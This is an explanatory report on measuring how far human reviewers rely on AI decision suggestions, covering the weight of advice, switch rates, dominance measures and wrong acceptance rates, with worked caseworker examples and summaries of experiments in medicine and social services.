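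Regression doesn't solve the problem of the three offices either, because a single fitted weight still averages over people who decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. An office that wants to know how its staff behave should also report how often each response occurs.

### The weight that minimises error

The 50% benchmark comes from experiments in which the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, or in which nobody has reason to think otherwise. A system that is more accurate than the reviewer should get more weight, and basic statistics can show how much.

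Assume that the reviewer's initial judgment and the suggestion are both right on average. Let *R* be the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors, which is a measure of their typical size, *S* the standard deviation of the system's errors, and *ρ* the correlation between the two. If she puts weight *w* on the suggestion, the error in her final decision is (1 − *w*) times her own error plus *w* times the system's. Its average square is:

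- (1 − *w*)²*R*² + *w*²*S*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρRS*

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

- best *w* = (*R*² − *ρRS*) / (*R*² + *S*² − 2*ρRS*)

Bednarik and Schultze give the formula for independent errors, where *ρ* is zero and the best weight is *R*² / (*R*² + *S*²). If the person and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation, unless their errors are identical.

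Suppose the errors in setting a weekly payment have a standard deviation of £20 for a reviewer and £10 for the system. If the errors are independent, the best weight is 400 / 500 = 0.8. If their correlation is 0.5, the best weight is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 1. The table shows the size of the errors in the final payments at different weights.

| Weight on the suggestion | Errors independent | Errors correlate at 0.5 |
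|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep own figure) | £20.00 | £20.00 |
| 0.39 (the meta-analysis average) | £12.81 | £14.55 |
| 0.5 (split the difference) | £11.18 | £13.23 |
| 0.8 | £8.94 | £10.58 |
| 1 (adopt the suggestion) | £10.00 | £10.00 |

A reviewer who moved 39% of the way, like the average participant in the experiments, would do worse in both columns than one who copied the system, and so would a reviewer who moved halfway. The best weight depends only on the ratio between the two standard deviations, so it would be the same for care hours if the reviewer were typically off by four hours and the system by two.

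Correlation raises the best weight here because the reviewer's judgment contains less information that the system lacks. At a correlation of 0.5, her judgment adds nothing useful to a fixed weighting, so the correct weight is 1. She would do best to adopt every suggestion, but her review would then do nothing to reduce errors.

At still higher correlations, the best weight exceeds 1. At 0.7 it is about 1.18, so a reviewer who assessed a client at 20 hours and saw a suggestion of 30 should award nearly 32. When both estimates tend to err in the same direction and hers tends to err by more, the right answer probably lies beyond the suggestion. Few reviewers would know the correlation well enough to act on this, but a weight above 1 is not always a mistake, and truncating weights at 1 would hide it.

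A reviewer also has to judge how accurate she is compared with the system. Bednarik and Schultze examine the effects of misjudging this. In the payment example with independent errors, the system's error variance is a quarter of hers. If she thinks it is three-quarters, she will give the suggestion a weight of 0.57, and her final errors will have a standard deviation of about £10.30, slightly worse than if she adopted every suggestion. Experience may not prevent this mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

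Soll and Larrick's finding that averaging was generally better than choosing does not rule out such high weights, because they compared only two strategies, averaging the figures equally and choosing one of them. Bednarik and Schultze also note that choosing does better when one party is much more accurate and it is easy to tell which. An agency that has tested its system may well be in this position.

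The formula assumes that neither party is biased. If the system's payments were £10 too high on average, the best weight with independent errors would fall from 0.8 to 0.67, although correcting the system would be better than lowering the weight. The formula also treats a payment that is £20 too low as no worse than one that is £20 too high, but the underpayment would be worse for a household short of money. Finally, the formula gives the best single weight for all cases, which may be wrong for a particular case. If a file shows that the system counted the same care need twice, the right weight in that case may be close to 0, however good the system is overall.

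An agency can estimate the best weight without working out the error variances separately if it has a sample of cases with an initial judgment, a suggestion and an independent reference answer. If neither the initial judgments nor the suggestions are biased, the best weight is the slope from a regression of (reference answer − initial judgment) on (suggestion − initial judgment). Replacing the reference answer with the final decision gives the weight the reviewers used. Both regressions give the same extra influence to cases where the suggestion is far from the initial judgment, so the agency can compare the two slopes directly, but it could not compare the best weight this way with an average ratio.

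Errors in the reference answers make the slope less precise but do not bias it, as long as they are unrelated to the reviewers' and the system's errors. If the people who supplied the reference answers had seen the suggestions, however, their answers would probably lean towards the system's suggestions and make the best weight look too high.

### Measuring influence without an initial judgment

An office that shows the suggestion from the start has no initial judgment to put into the formula. Asking caseworkers afterwards what they would have decided is a poor substitute. *Assimilation to External Cues*, by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, groups advice taking with hindsight bias among the effects that draw estimates towards an outside value. Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember an earlier estimate as closer to the answer than it was. A caseworker who has seen "30 hours" may sincerely believe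 she would have said 28.

Making everyone record a judgment first would solve the problem of memory but could change the behaviour the agency wants to measure. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* reports three studies in which people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Suspending their own judgment made people less egocentric in using those opinions and more accurate. The weight measured in a judgment-first trial may therefore understate the suggestions' influence in the office's normal procedure.

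Fitting a regression to ordinary records, with the suggestion as the only predictor, does not work either. Rebholz and colleagues use such a model for chains of participants who each revise the previous person's answer without first making an independent judgment. In an office, the caseworker's award and the system's suggestion both depend on the client's needs. If she awards 24 hours without looking at the system's suggestion of 25, the model would still give the suggestion a weight of 0.96.

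The remaining option is to vary the suggested number at random. The other related effect in Rebholz, Röseler and Groß's group is anchoring, in which even an irrelevant number can pull estimates towards it. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced a way to measure this pull in 1995, the anchoring index. One group of people sees a low number, another sees a high one, and the index compares their answers:

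- anchoring index = (median answer after high number − median answer after low number) / (high number − low number)

Suppose caseworkers assess the same set of files, and a random half see suggestions of 24 hours while the rest see 30. If the median awards are 25 and 29 hours, the index is (29 − 25) / (30 − 24), or about 0.67. An index of 0 would mean that the suggestion made no difference to the median award, and an index of 1 would mean that the median award rose by as much as the suggestion did.

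This works because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in what they would have decided without a suggestion. If everyone put the same weight on the suggestion, the difference between the groups' average awards would be that weight times the difference between the suggestions. An index that used averages instead of medians would therefore estimate the weight of advice without anyone recording an initial judgment. It would also pick up influence that a judgment-first trial misses, such as the effect of already knowing the system's figure on how a caseworker reads the file.

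In most anchoring experiments the number is arbitrary, so any influence it has on the answer is an error. A decision suggestion usually contains information, so an index of 0.8 might be about right, and the agency still needs reference answers to find the best weight. Caseworkers should not know which numbers the agency has altered, because they would have good reason to ignore those numbers. Using closed or practice files avoids giving real clients the wrong hours, although staff may behave differently if they realise that their decisions won't affect anyone.

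The caseworker's own estimate and the system's suggestion should differ by about as much as they ordinarily do. In an experiment that Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed, people estimated distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. An index based on absurd suggestions could therefore understate how far people follow plausible ones.

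The test also needs a fair number of decisions. If awards have a standard deviation of 8 hours and the agency collects 200 independent awards in each group, the 95% margin of error on an index based on averages is about ±0.26. Most of the variation in awards comes from differences between clients, so comparing awards for the same file under both numbers would narrow the margin considerably.

An index of 0.67, like an average weight of 0.67, could come from every caseworker moving two-thirds of the way toward the suggested number, or from two-thirds of them copying it while the rest ignore it. The individual awards help to distinguish these cases. If many caseworkers award exactly 24 hours when they see 24, and others award exactly 30 for the same file when they see 30, a good part of the index comes from copying.

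## What do switch rates show?

When a yes-or-no suggestion contradicts a reviewer's initial judgment, she can only switch to it or keep her own answer. The switch rate is the share of these disagreements in which she switches.

Suppose a caseworker decides 200 yes-or-no cases and records her own judgment before she sees each suggestion. Her initial judgment differs from the suggestion in 40 of them. A later review finds that the suggestion was right in 25 of those 40 cases and that she was right in the other 15.

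| | She switched | She kept her answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Caseworker right | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| All disagreements | 29 | 11 | 40 |

Her switch rate is 29 / 40, or 72.5%. If the agency divides by all 200 cases instead, it gets 14.5%.

### Two denominators

Researchers use both calculations, sometimes under the same name. The "switch rate" in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) covers only cases of initial disagreement. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, treat "switch rate" as another name for the share of all cases in which people change their decision. They define "switch fraction" as a share of disagreements when they review earlier work, but as a share of all cases in their own framework.

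The choice of denominator matters because the all-cases figure also depends on how often the reviewer disagrees. If the caseworker had disagreed in 80 cases and still switched in 72.5% of them, her all-cases figure would have doubled to 29%, although she responded to disagreement as before. An agency should divide by disagreements if it wants to know how she treats suggestions she disagrees with, and by all cases if it wants to know what share of the office's decisions changed.

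Two papers on the same experiments allow a comparison with real data. In each experiment, doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) divides by the number of disagreements, while Campagner and colleagues divide by the total number of cases.

| Experiment | Switches per disagreement | Switches per case |
|---|---|---|
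| Spinal X-rays | 44% | 19% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 32% | 10% |
| Knee MRI scans | 13% | 3% |

When they initially disagreed with the AI, doctors reading X-rays followed it about 1.4 times as often as doctors reading heart tracings. The ratio in the last column is higher, at almost two, because the X-ray readers also disagreed with the AI more often.

Even the rate per disagreement depends on which cases people disagree about. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of disagreements when they were least confident in their own, and in 35.9% when they were most confident. A caseworker who gets the hardest files will therefore probably switch more often than a colleague who gets easy ones, even if they view the system the same way.

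### Did she switch in the right cases?

The switch rate would be the same if all 29 switches had been mistakes, or as many as the 15 cases allow. With reference answers, the agency can also calculate the two rates from the appropriateness definition:

- relative AI reliance (corrections accepted) = 20 / 25 = 80%
- relative self-reliance (errors resisted) = 6 / 15 = 40%

The caseworker switched in 80% of the cases where the suggestion would have corrected her mistake, but also in 60% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

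A third measure, accuracy within disagreements, combines the two. She ended up right in 26 of the 40 cases (65%), accepting 20 corrections and resisting six errors. Always switching would have made her right in 25 cases (62.5%), and never switching in 15 (37.5%). She therefore made 11 more correct decisions than she would have by keeping her initial judgments, but only one more than by accepting every suggestion, because she also refused five corrections.

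Accuracy within disagreements is hard to compare between offices because it depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a better system had been right in 35 of the 40 disagreements, and the caseworker had kept the same two rates. She would have been right in 28 + 2 cases, or 75%, up from 65%. Always switching would have given her 87.5%.

### Testing the two rates on hotel reviews

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) introduced the idea of measuring appropriate reliance in two dimensions. In the 2023 experiment with fake hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 199. Each participant classified 16 reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong for half of them. One group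 saw only the advice, while the other also saw which words had influenced the classifier.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce under-reliance without making people follow more bad advice.

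They also read the 71.9% as a sign that people who saw only the advice could recognise when it was wrong, but the other rate makes this doubtful. These people switched in 29.6% of the disagreements where the advice was right, and in 28.1% (100 − 71.9) of those where it was wrong. They seem to have resisted bad advice mainly because they resisted most advice. With highlighted words, the two figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, so there was at least some sign that people could tell good advice from bad. A high value on either rate means little without the other, since someone who never switches scores 100% on self-reliance.

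The task was hard, and people did only slightly better than a coin toss. Neither group was significantly more accurate with advice than without it.

### Dominance measures

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, approach the same records by asking how far a technology dominates the people who use it. As Campagner and colleagues define the measures, *dominance strength* is the share of all cases in which people change their decision after seeing the suggestion. *Dominance orientation* is the direction of those changes:

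- dominance orientation = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong answer) / all changes

Orientation runs from −1, when every change is for the worse, to 1, when every change is for the better. If the caseworker changed none of her decisions in the 160 cases where she initially agreed with the suggestion, her dominance strength is 14.5% and her orientation is (20 − 9) / 29, or 0.38.

Multiplying strength by orientation gives the net effect on accuracy, here 5.5 percentage points, or 11 cases in 200. The X-ray experiment had a strength of 0.24 and an orientation of 0.39, which implies a gain of about 9.4 points. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini report the same gain from comparing accuracy before and after the advice. An agency can use the two measures to see whether a small gain came from a few good changes or from many changes that mostly cancelled out.

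Strength includes changes in any direction, even away from an answer that the system has confirmed. *Deference strength* counts only changes toward the suggestion. In the X-ray experiment it was 0.19, so about a fifth of the changes were away from the suggestion. Those doctors may have noticed something on a second look, which "dominance" does not describe well.

Campagner and colleagues object to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because each uses only part of the sample, which tends to make the estimates imprecise. They propose two odds ratios that use every case. *Automation bias* compares the odds of giving up a right answer for a wrong suggestion with the odds of keeping the right answer. *Self-anchoring bias* compares the odds of refusing a correction with the odds of accepting one. A value well above 1 is evidence of the bias. For the caseworker:

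- automation bias = (9 / 191) / (6 / 194) = 1.52
- self-anchoring bias = (5 / 195) / (20 / 180) = 0.23

The variance formula that Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini use gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 4.4 for her automation bias. If she had reviewed 2,000 cases with the same 40 disagreements, the interval would be 0.53 to 4.2. The extra 1,800 cases would give the agency almost no information about how she handles a wrong suggestion when she is right, because that situation would still have arisen only 15 times.

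In the medical experiments, which involved more than 300 clinicians, these measures suggest too little reliance. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini found that doctors switched in 28% of disagreements on average. The pooled automation bias was about 0.2 and the pooled self-anchoring bias about 2. The paper's text and table give slightly different values, but both suggest too little reliance. The most extreme results came from the MRI experiment, where Campagner and colleagues reported a self-anchoring bias of 6.94 and an automation bias of 0.02, meaning that the radiologists rarely gave up a right answer but refused most of the corrections they were offered. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini conclude that disuse is a more serious obstacle than misuse, contrary to the usual worry about automation.

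### Errors that start as agreement

The switch-based rates all exclude the 160 cases in which the caseworker and the system agreed from the start. If both were wrong in 16 of these, her final decisions would include 30 errors: 9 bad switches, 5 refused corrections and 16 shared mistakes. The analysis would miss the shared mistakes, which make up more than half of her errors.

In the ECG experiment, Campagner and colleagues report that the doctors' final answers matched the AI's in 79% of cases, and that 27% of those matching answers were wrong. The doctor therefore agreed with a wrong suggestion in about 21% of all cases. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one made up only about 1.5% of all cases. In nearly all the other cases where the doctor agreed with a wrong suggestion, the doctor had made the mistake before seeing the AI's answer. An assessment based only on switching would have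 made the doctors look hard to mislead and missed most of the errors they shared with the AI.

Campagner and colleagues try to include such cases by using confidence ratings. Their appropriate reliance score counts cases where the doctor and the AI are both right and the doctor becomes more confident, and cases where both are wrong and the doctor becomes less confident. It also counts every correct switch, every correct answer kept against wrong advice, and the rare cases where the doctor and the AI make the same error but the doctor then switches to the right answer. The score is the total divided by the number of cases.

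A doctor who starts out right and fully confident can't become more confident, so the score gives her no credit for that case. The caseworker would get 26 / 200, or 13%, from her disagreements, and the rest of her score would depend on how her confidence changed in the other 160 cases. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini label anything below 20% "insufficient", which seems harsh for someone who may have been right in most of those cases. The score also varies widely with how researchers handle the ratings. The two papers give 0.52 and 0.17 for the same ECG experiment, possibly because it lacked usable confidence data.

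### How many disagreements are enough?

The caseworker's relative self-reliance of 40% is based on 15 cases. Its 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 64%, so she might resist most wrong suggestions or only a fifth of them. Her relative AI reliance is based on 25 cases, with an interval of about 61% to 91%. She switched in 80% of the cases where the suggestion was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. The agency therefore can't tell from these cases whether she distinguishes good suggestions from bad ones.

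Estimating her self-reliance to within ten percentage points would require about 92 cases in which she was right and the system was wrong. If 15 of every 200 files were such cases, she would have to judge more than 1,200 files, twice each. With a more accurate system she would have to judge even more, because the system would be wrong less often.

Dividing by all 200 cases doesn't solve this. The interval for the 14.5% figure is about 10% to 20%. Relative to the figure itself, that is wider than the 57% to 84% interval around the 72.5% switch rate, although it spans far fewer percentage points.

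Experiments usually address the problem by pooling data across participants. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had only 206 initial disagreements from 27 participants, about eight each. Schemmer and colleagues' participants would also have had around eight each, roughly four of each kind. The pooled data can be enough to compare two groups, but an agency would have very little data for assessing one person.

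### Does judging first change the decision?

Recording an initial judgment could affect the final decision in two ways. A reviewer may be reluctant to change an answer she has committed to, so she would switch less often whether the suggestion is right or wrong. This would raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance. Or she may read the file more carefully because she has to answer alone first, which should help her tell good suggestions from bad ones and could raise both measures.

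Neither rate can be calculated for people who see the suggestion from the start, so researchers have to compare their final decisions with those of people who decide first and see the suggestion afterwards. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight completed their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it.

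The judgment-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Their final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time, compared with 91% in the suggestion-first group. Most findings were absent from most images, so high agreement was easy to reach. The difference between the groups was larger when the AI flagged a finding as present. The judgment-first radiologists also marked it as present in 65% of those cases, and the suggestion-first radiologists did so in 71%.

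The AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could also isolate the flag's influence by comparing images just below and just above that threshold. The chance that a radiologist marked the finding jumped at the threshold by 24 percentage points in the suggestion-first group and by 11 in the judgment-first group. The images on either side should have been about equally convincing, so the flag probably caused the jumps.

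For findings on which radiologists usually agree, and for which the reference answers were therefore most reliable, accuracy was as follows.

| | Suggestion first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

This looks more like commitment than careful reading, since the judgment-first group did better only when the AI was wrong. But the differences are small and the groups were tiny. Overall accuracy was 91% for suggestion-first and 90% for judgment-first, compared with 94% for the AI alone. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though the radiologists' speeds varied too much to rule out a modest delay from judging first.

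The size of the effect varies across other experiments. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which judging first slightly improved predictions, one of their own that found no difference, and one by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a psychiatry study of 373 participants assessing the risk of violence, in which three interventions designed to interrupt automatic acceptance did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

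The explanation people read after committing to an answer may also affect their reliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation. The paper suggests that an argument against a person's own answer may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

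All the medical experiments behind the finding of widespread disuse were judgment-first, so some of the doctors' reluctance to switch may come from the procedure. The same doctors might follow the AI more if they saw its answer from the start. Schemmer and colleagues raise this possibility about their own low figure for relative AI reliance, and call their measurement an approximation of real behaviour.

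An agency could check by randomly assigning closed files to the two procedures and comparing how often the final decisions are right, separately for correct and incorrect suggestions. Schemmer and colleagues suggest another method: training a model on cases that people decided without help and using it to predict their initial judgments. This would leave the normal procedure unchanged, but the model could only estimate what a reviewer would have thought. It would be least reliable on unusual files, where the reviewer's own judgment matters most.

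## How often do reviewers accept a suggestion that is wrong?

The wrong acceptance rate, also called agreement-when-wrong, is the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer accepts. Calculating it requires only the suggestion, the final decision and a reference answer, so an office can use it even if its reviewers see the suggestion from the start.

The wrong acceptance rate also reflects the harm that people worry about more directly than agreement or switching does. A household loses its allowance when the system wrongly suggests refusal and the caseworker signs, whether she changed her mind or agreed from the outset. If an agency defends its system by saying that a person checks every case, the wrong acceptance rate measures how often that check fails.

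### Why one rate is not enough

A reviewer can get a wrong acceptance rate of zero by rejecting every suggestion, so an agency also needs the wrong override rate, which is the share of correct suggestions that the reviewer rejects. The table gives both rates for caseworkers A, B and C, who each reviewed 1,000 suggestions of which 950 were correct, and for a reviewer who rejects every suggestion.

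| Reviewer | Wrong acceptance rate | Wrong override rate | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 1.1% | 98% |
| C | 96% | 5.1% | 90.4% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 5% |

The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. B's rates are 20% and 1.1%, but she made ten mistakes of each kind. If she became more suspicious, and her wrong acceptance rate halved to 10% while her wrong override rate rose to 3%, she would accept five fewer wrong suggestions and reject about 18 more correct ones. That might still be worth it if the errors she stopped accepting were wrongful refusals and the extra overrides led to small overpayments, so it helps to report the rates separately for suggestions to grant and suggestions to refuse.

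*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that, in clear-cut scenarios, community health workers in India followed 58.7% of a chatbot's wrong answers and rejected 15.3% of its correct ones. The workers could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent.

### What the reviewer would have got wrong anyway

Some reviewers who accept a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake without it. To find out how much damage the suggestions do, an agency has to subtract those mistakes:

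- effect of wrong suggestions = error rate with the wrong suggestion − error rate on the same cases without it

The caseworker who recorded an initial judgment in 200 cases received wrong suggestions in 31 of them and accepted 25 of those suggestions (81%). But in 16 of the 31 cases (52%), she had made the same mistake before she saw the suggestion. The suggestions therefore added nine errors, or 29 percentage points.

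If the agency is deciding whether to keep the system, it should weigh the 29 points against the mistakes that correct suggestions prevented. The 81% is more relevant if the agency is counting on the caseworker to catch the system's errors, because it includes all the errors she let through, whatever the cause.

When reviewers in an office see the suggestion first, they have to be compared with other reviewers who decide the same files without it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment of this kind with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, and the other 94 saw answers from a simulated chatbot that was right between 53% and 100% of the time. The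 results below are for the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion.

| Suggestion shown | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Wrong | 18.5% |
| Correct | 72.9% |

Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got 81.5% of the questions wrong, while the control group got 62% of the same questions wrong. About three-quarters of the first group's errors would therefore probably have happened without the suggestion. The paper's estimate of the effect of a wrong suggestion is 18 percentage points, slightly less than the 19.5-point difference between the groups.

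Both groups answered the same questions, which matters because the ones the chatbot got wrong were also harder than average for people. The control group did better across the whole test, getting 49% right. Comparing the 18.5% with that 49% would have overstated the harm of wrong suggestions by half.

The 81.5% is also an upper limit on the wrong acceptance rate, because each question had four or five options and some caseworkers may have rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and chosen another wrong one. The wrong override rate is known to be 27.1%, because anyone who answered wrongly after seeing a correct suggestion had rejected it. Gosciak and colleagues think rejected correct suggestions will be the larger problem as chatbots improve.

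Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, where they cut the share of right answers by about two-thirds. That figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it makes sense that accuracy would fall further on questions caseworkers would have done well on alone. An agency could miss this if it looked only at average accuracy, since even the least accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' overall scores by about eight points. The caseworkers do not seem to have noticed how accurate their chatbot was, as the correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04.

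The test differed from office work in ways that could skew the results in either direction. The researchers asked people not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker at her desk could open the policy manual. But she might also have a queue of clients and less time to think.

### Comparing wrong suggestions with correct ones

Many experiments have no unaided group, so they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones. This produces a larger effect, because it also counts the loss of the help that a correct suggestion would have given. In the food stamp experiment, the gap between correct and wrong suggestions was 54.4 points, of which 19.5 were harm relative to having no suggestion and 34.9 were lost help.

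The same problem affects a much-cited 2023 study of mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assign each one to a category on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

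| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this study the clearest experimental estimate of the tendency to accept automated recommendations against contrary evidence. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and made many errors. The lack of a comparison with unaided reading is at least as serious a limitation. Even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong, but the study cannot show how many of those mammograms they would have misread without a suggestion.

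A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and offered them ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so the training did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial has a similar limitation, because the control group had good advice and some of the 14 points may come from the benefit of that advice.

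That average also covers all six cases, three of which had sound recommendations in both groups. If doctors did equally well on those three, the drop on the altered ones was about 28 points. Doctors could also ignore the chatbot, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% in both groups consulted it. Someone who never opens a suggestion can't accept it, so an agency whose staff can choose whether to look should calculate the acceptance rate from the wrong suggestions they saw, not from all those offered.

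### The same acceptance rate with opposite effects

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares how readers judged the same mammograms with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system marked any area to which it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the system missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

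The readers missed 61% of the cancers that the system missed, and raised false alarms in 61% of the healthy cases where it did (both figures are medians across readers). They therefore accepted both kinds of wrong suggestion equally often, but the effects were opposite. Working alone, the readers had missed only 29% of the same cancers, so the system raised their miss rate by 32 points. They had raised false alarms in 79% of the same healthy cases, so their false alarm rate was 18 points lower with the system, even though its suggestions were wrong.

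AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case on which the AI placed three marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when they worked alone, but only two did when they saw the AI's wrong suggestions. The system displayed its scores, and a low score may have reassured readers even though the researchers' threshold counted the mark as an alarm. Practice could also have helped, since everyone read the cases without AI first, but it would not explain why they missed more cancers the second time.

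In judgment-first experiments, people answer before they see the suggestion, so each final answer can be compared with an unaided one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the doctors' final answers were wrong in 61 of those 92. In 44 of the 61, the doctors had already been wrong before they saw the model's answer, and in the other 17 they changed a right answer to a wrong one. When the model was right, about 10% of final answers were wrong.

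| Wrong suggestions | Error rate with suggestion | Error rate without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamp questions (Gosciak and colleagues) | 81.5% | 62% | +19.5 points |
| Skin conditions (Chanda and colleagues) | 66.3% | 47.8% | +18.5 points |
| Missed cancers (Taib and colleagues) | 61% | 29% | +32 points |
| False alarms (Taib and colleagues) | 61% | 79% | −18 points |

Doctors abandoned a correct answer more often when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw such support and in two of the 25 where they did not. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously, although the instructions said to judge the answer and its sources separately. Even so, attaching sources to a system's suggestions may make them harder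 to check when a source seems to support a mistake.

### Spotting an error and acting on it

Reviewers can also notice that a suggestion is wrong without changing anything. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been changed.

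The experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors, where catching an error meant rating their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They raised false alarms on 10% of the system's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off.

Experts revised 21% of their own scores where the system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so the revision rate alone would hardly have shown that they could tell wrong scores from correct ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own scores.

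In this experiment, leaving a score unchanged was often the right response. An expert who had already given a video a 4 and then saw an implausible 1 could reject the 1 by keeping her score. After a planted error, experts moved their score towards the error and away from the reference answer in only about 11 of 312 ratings (17% of revisions). They failed to catch 56% of planted errors, but planted errors moved fewer than 4% of their scores in the wrong direction.

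If a suggestion takes effect unless someone changes it, a caseworker who thinks "that income figure looks odd" but signs anyway has accepted the error. An agency should therefore calculate the wrong acceptance rate from final decisions, and treat comments or agreement ratings as separate evidence of whether people noticed the error.

### How an answer comes to count as wrong

All of these rates depend on reference answers, and a few mistakes in those answers can make the rates surprisingly inaccurate. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a perfect reviewer accepts those 950 suggestions and overrides the other 50. If the audit team that sets the reference answers gets a random 3% of them wrong, it will label about 77 suggestions as wrong, but 28 or 29 of those will be correct suggestions that the reviewer rightly accepted. Her measured wrong acceptance rate will be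 37% when it should be zero.

This problem gets worse as the system becomes more accurate, because real errors become rarer while the auditors' mistakes do not. The agency can correct for this with little effort by having someone else recheck the 77 files before it counts anything against the reviewer.

Most experiments with professionals rely on experts to determine the correct answers. For the food stamp questions, two specialists who had audited such cases for state agencies had to confirm each answer. But experts can all miss the same error. One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI system flagged the mistake. If the experts' consensus had been the reference answer, the AI system's correct criticism would have counted as a wrong suggestion.

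Dong and colleagues instead had one researcher set the reference answers after reading the experts' scores, their discussion and the AI's commentary. This fixes the DNA problem but may bias the answers towards the AI. Seeing the AI's output reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points when measured against this researcher's answers, and by 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against four alternatives that used only the experts' blind scores. The experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores was almost the same under all five sets of answers.

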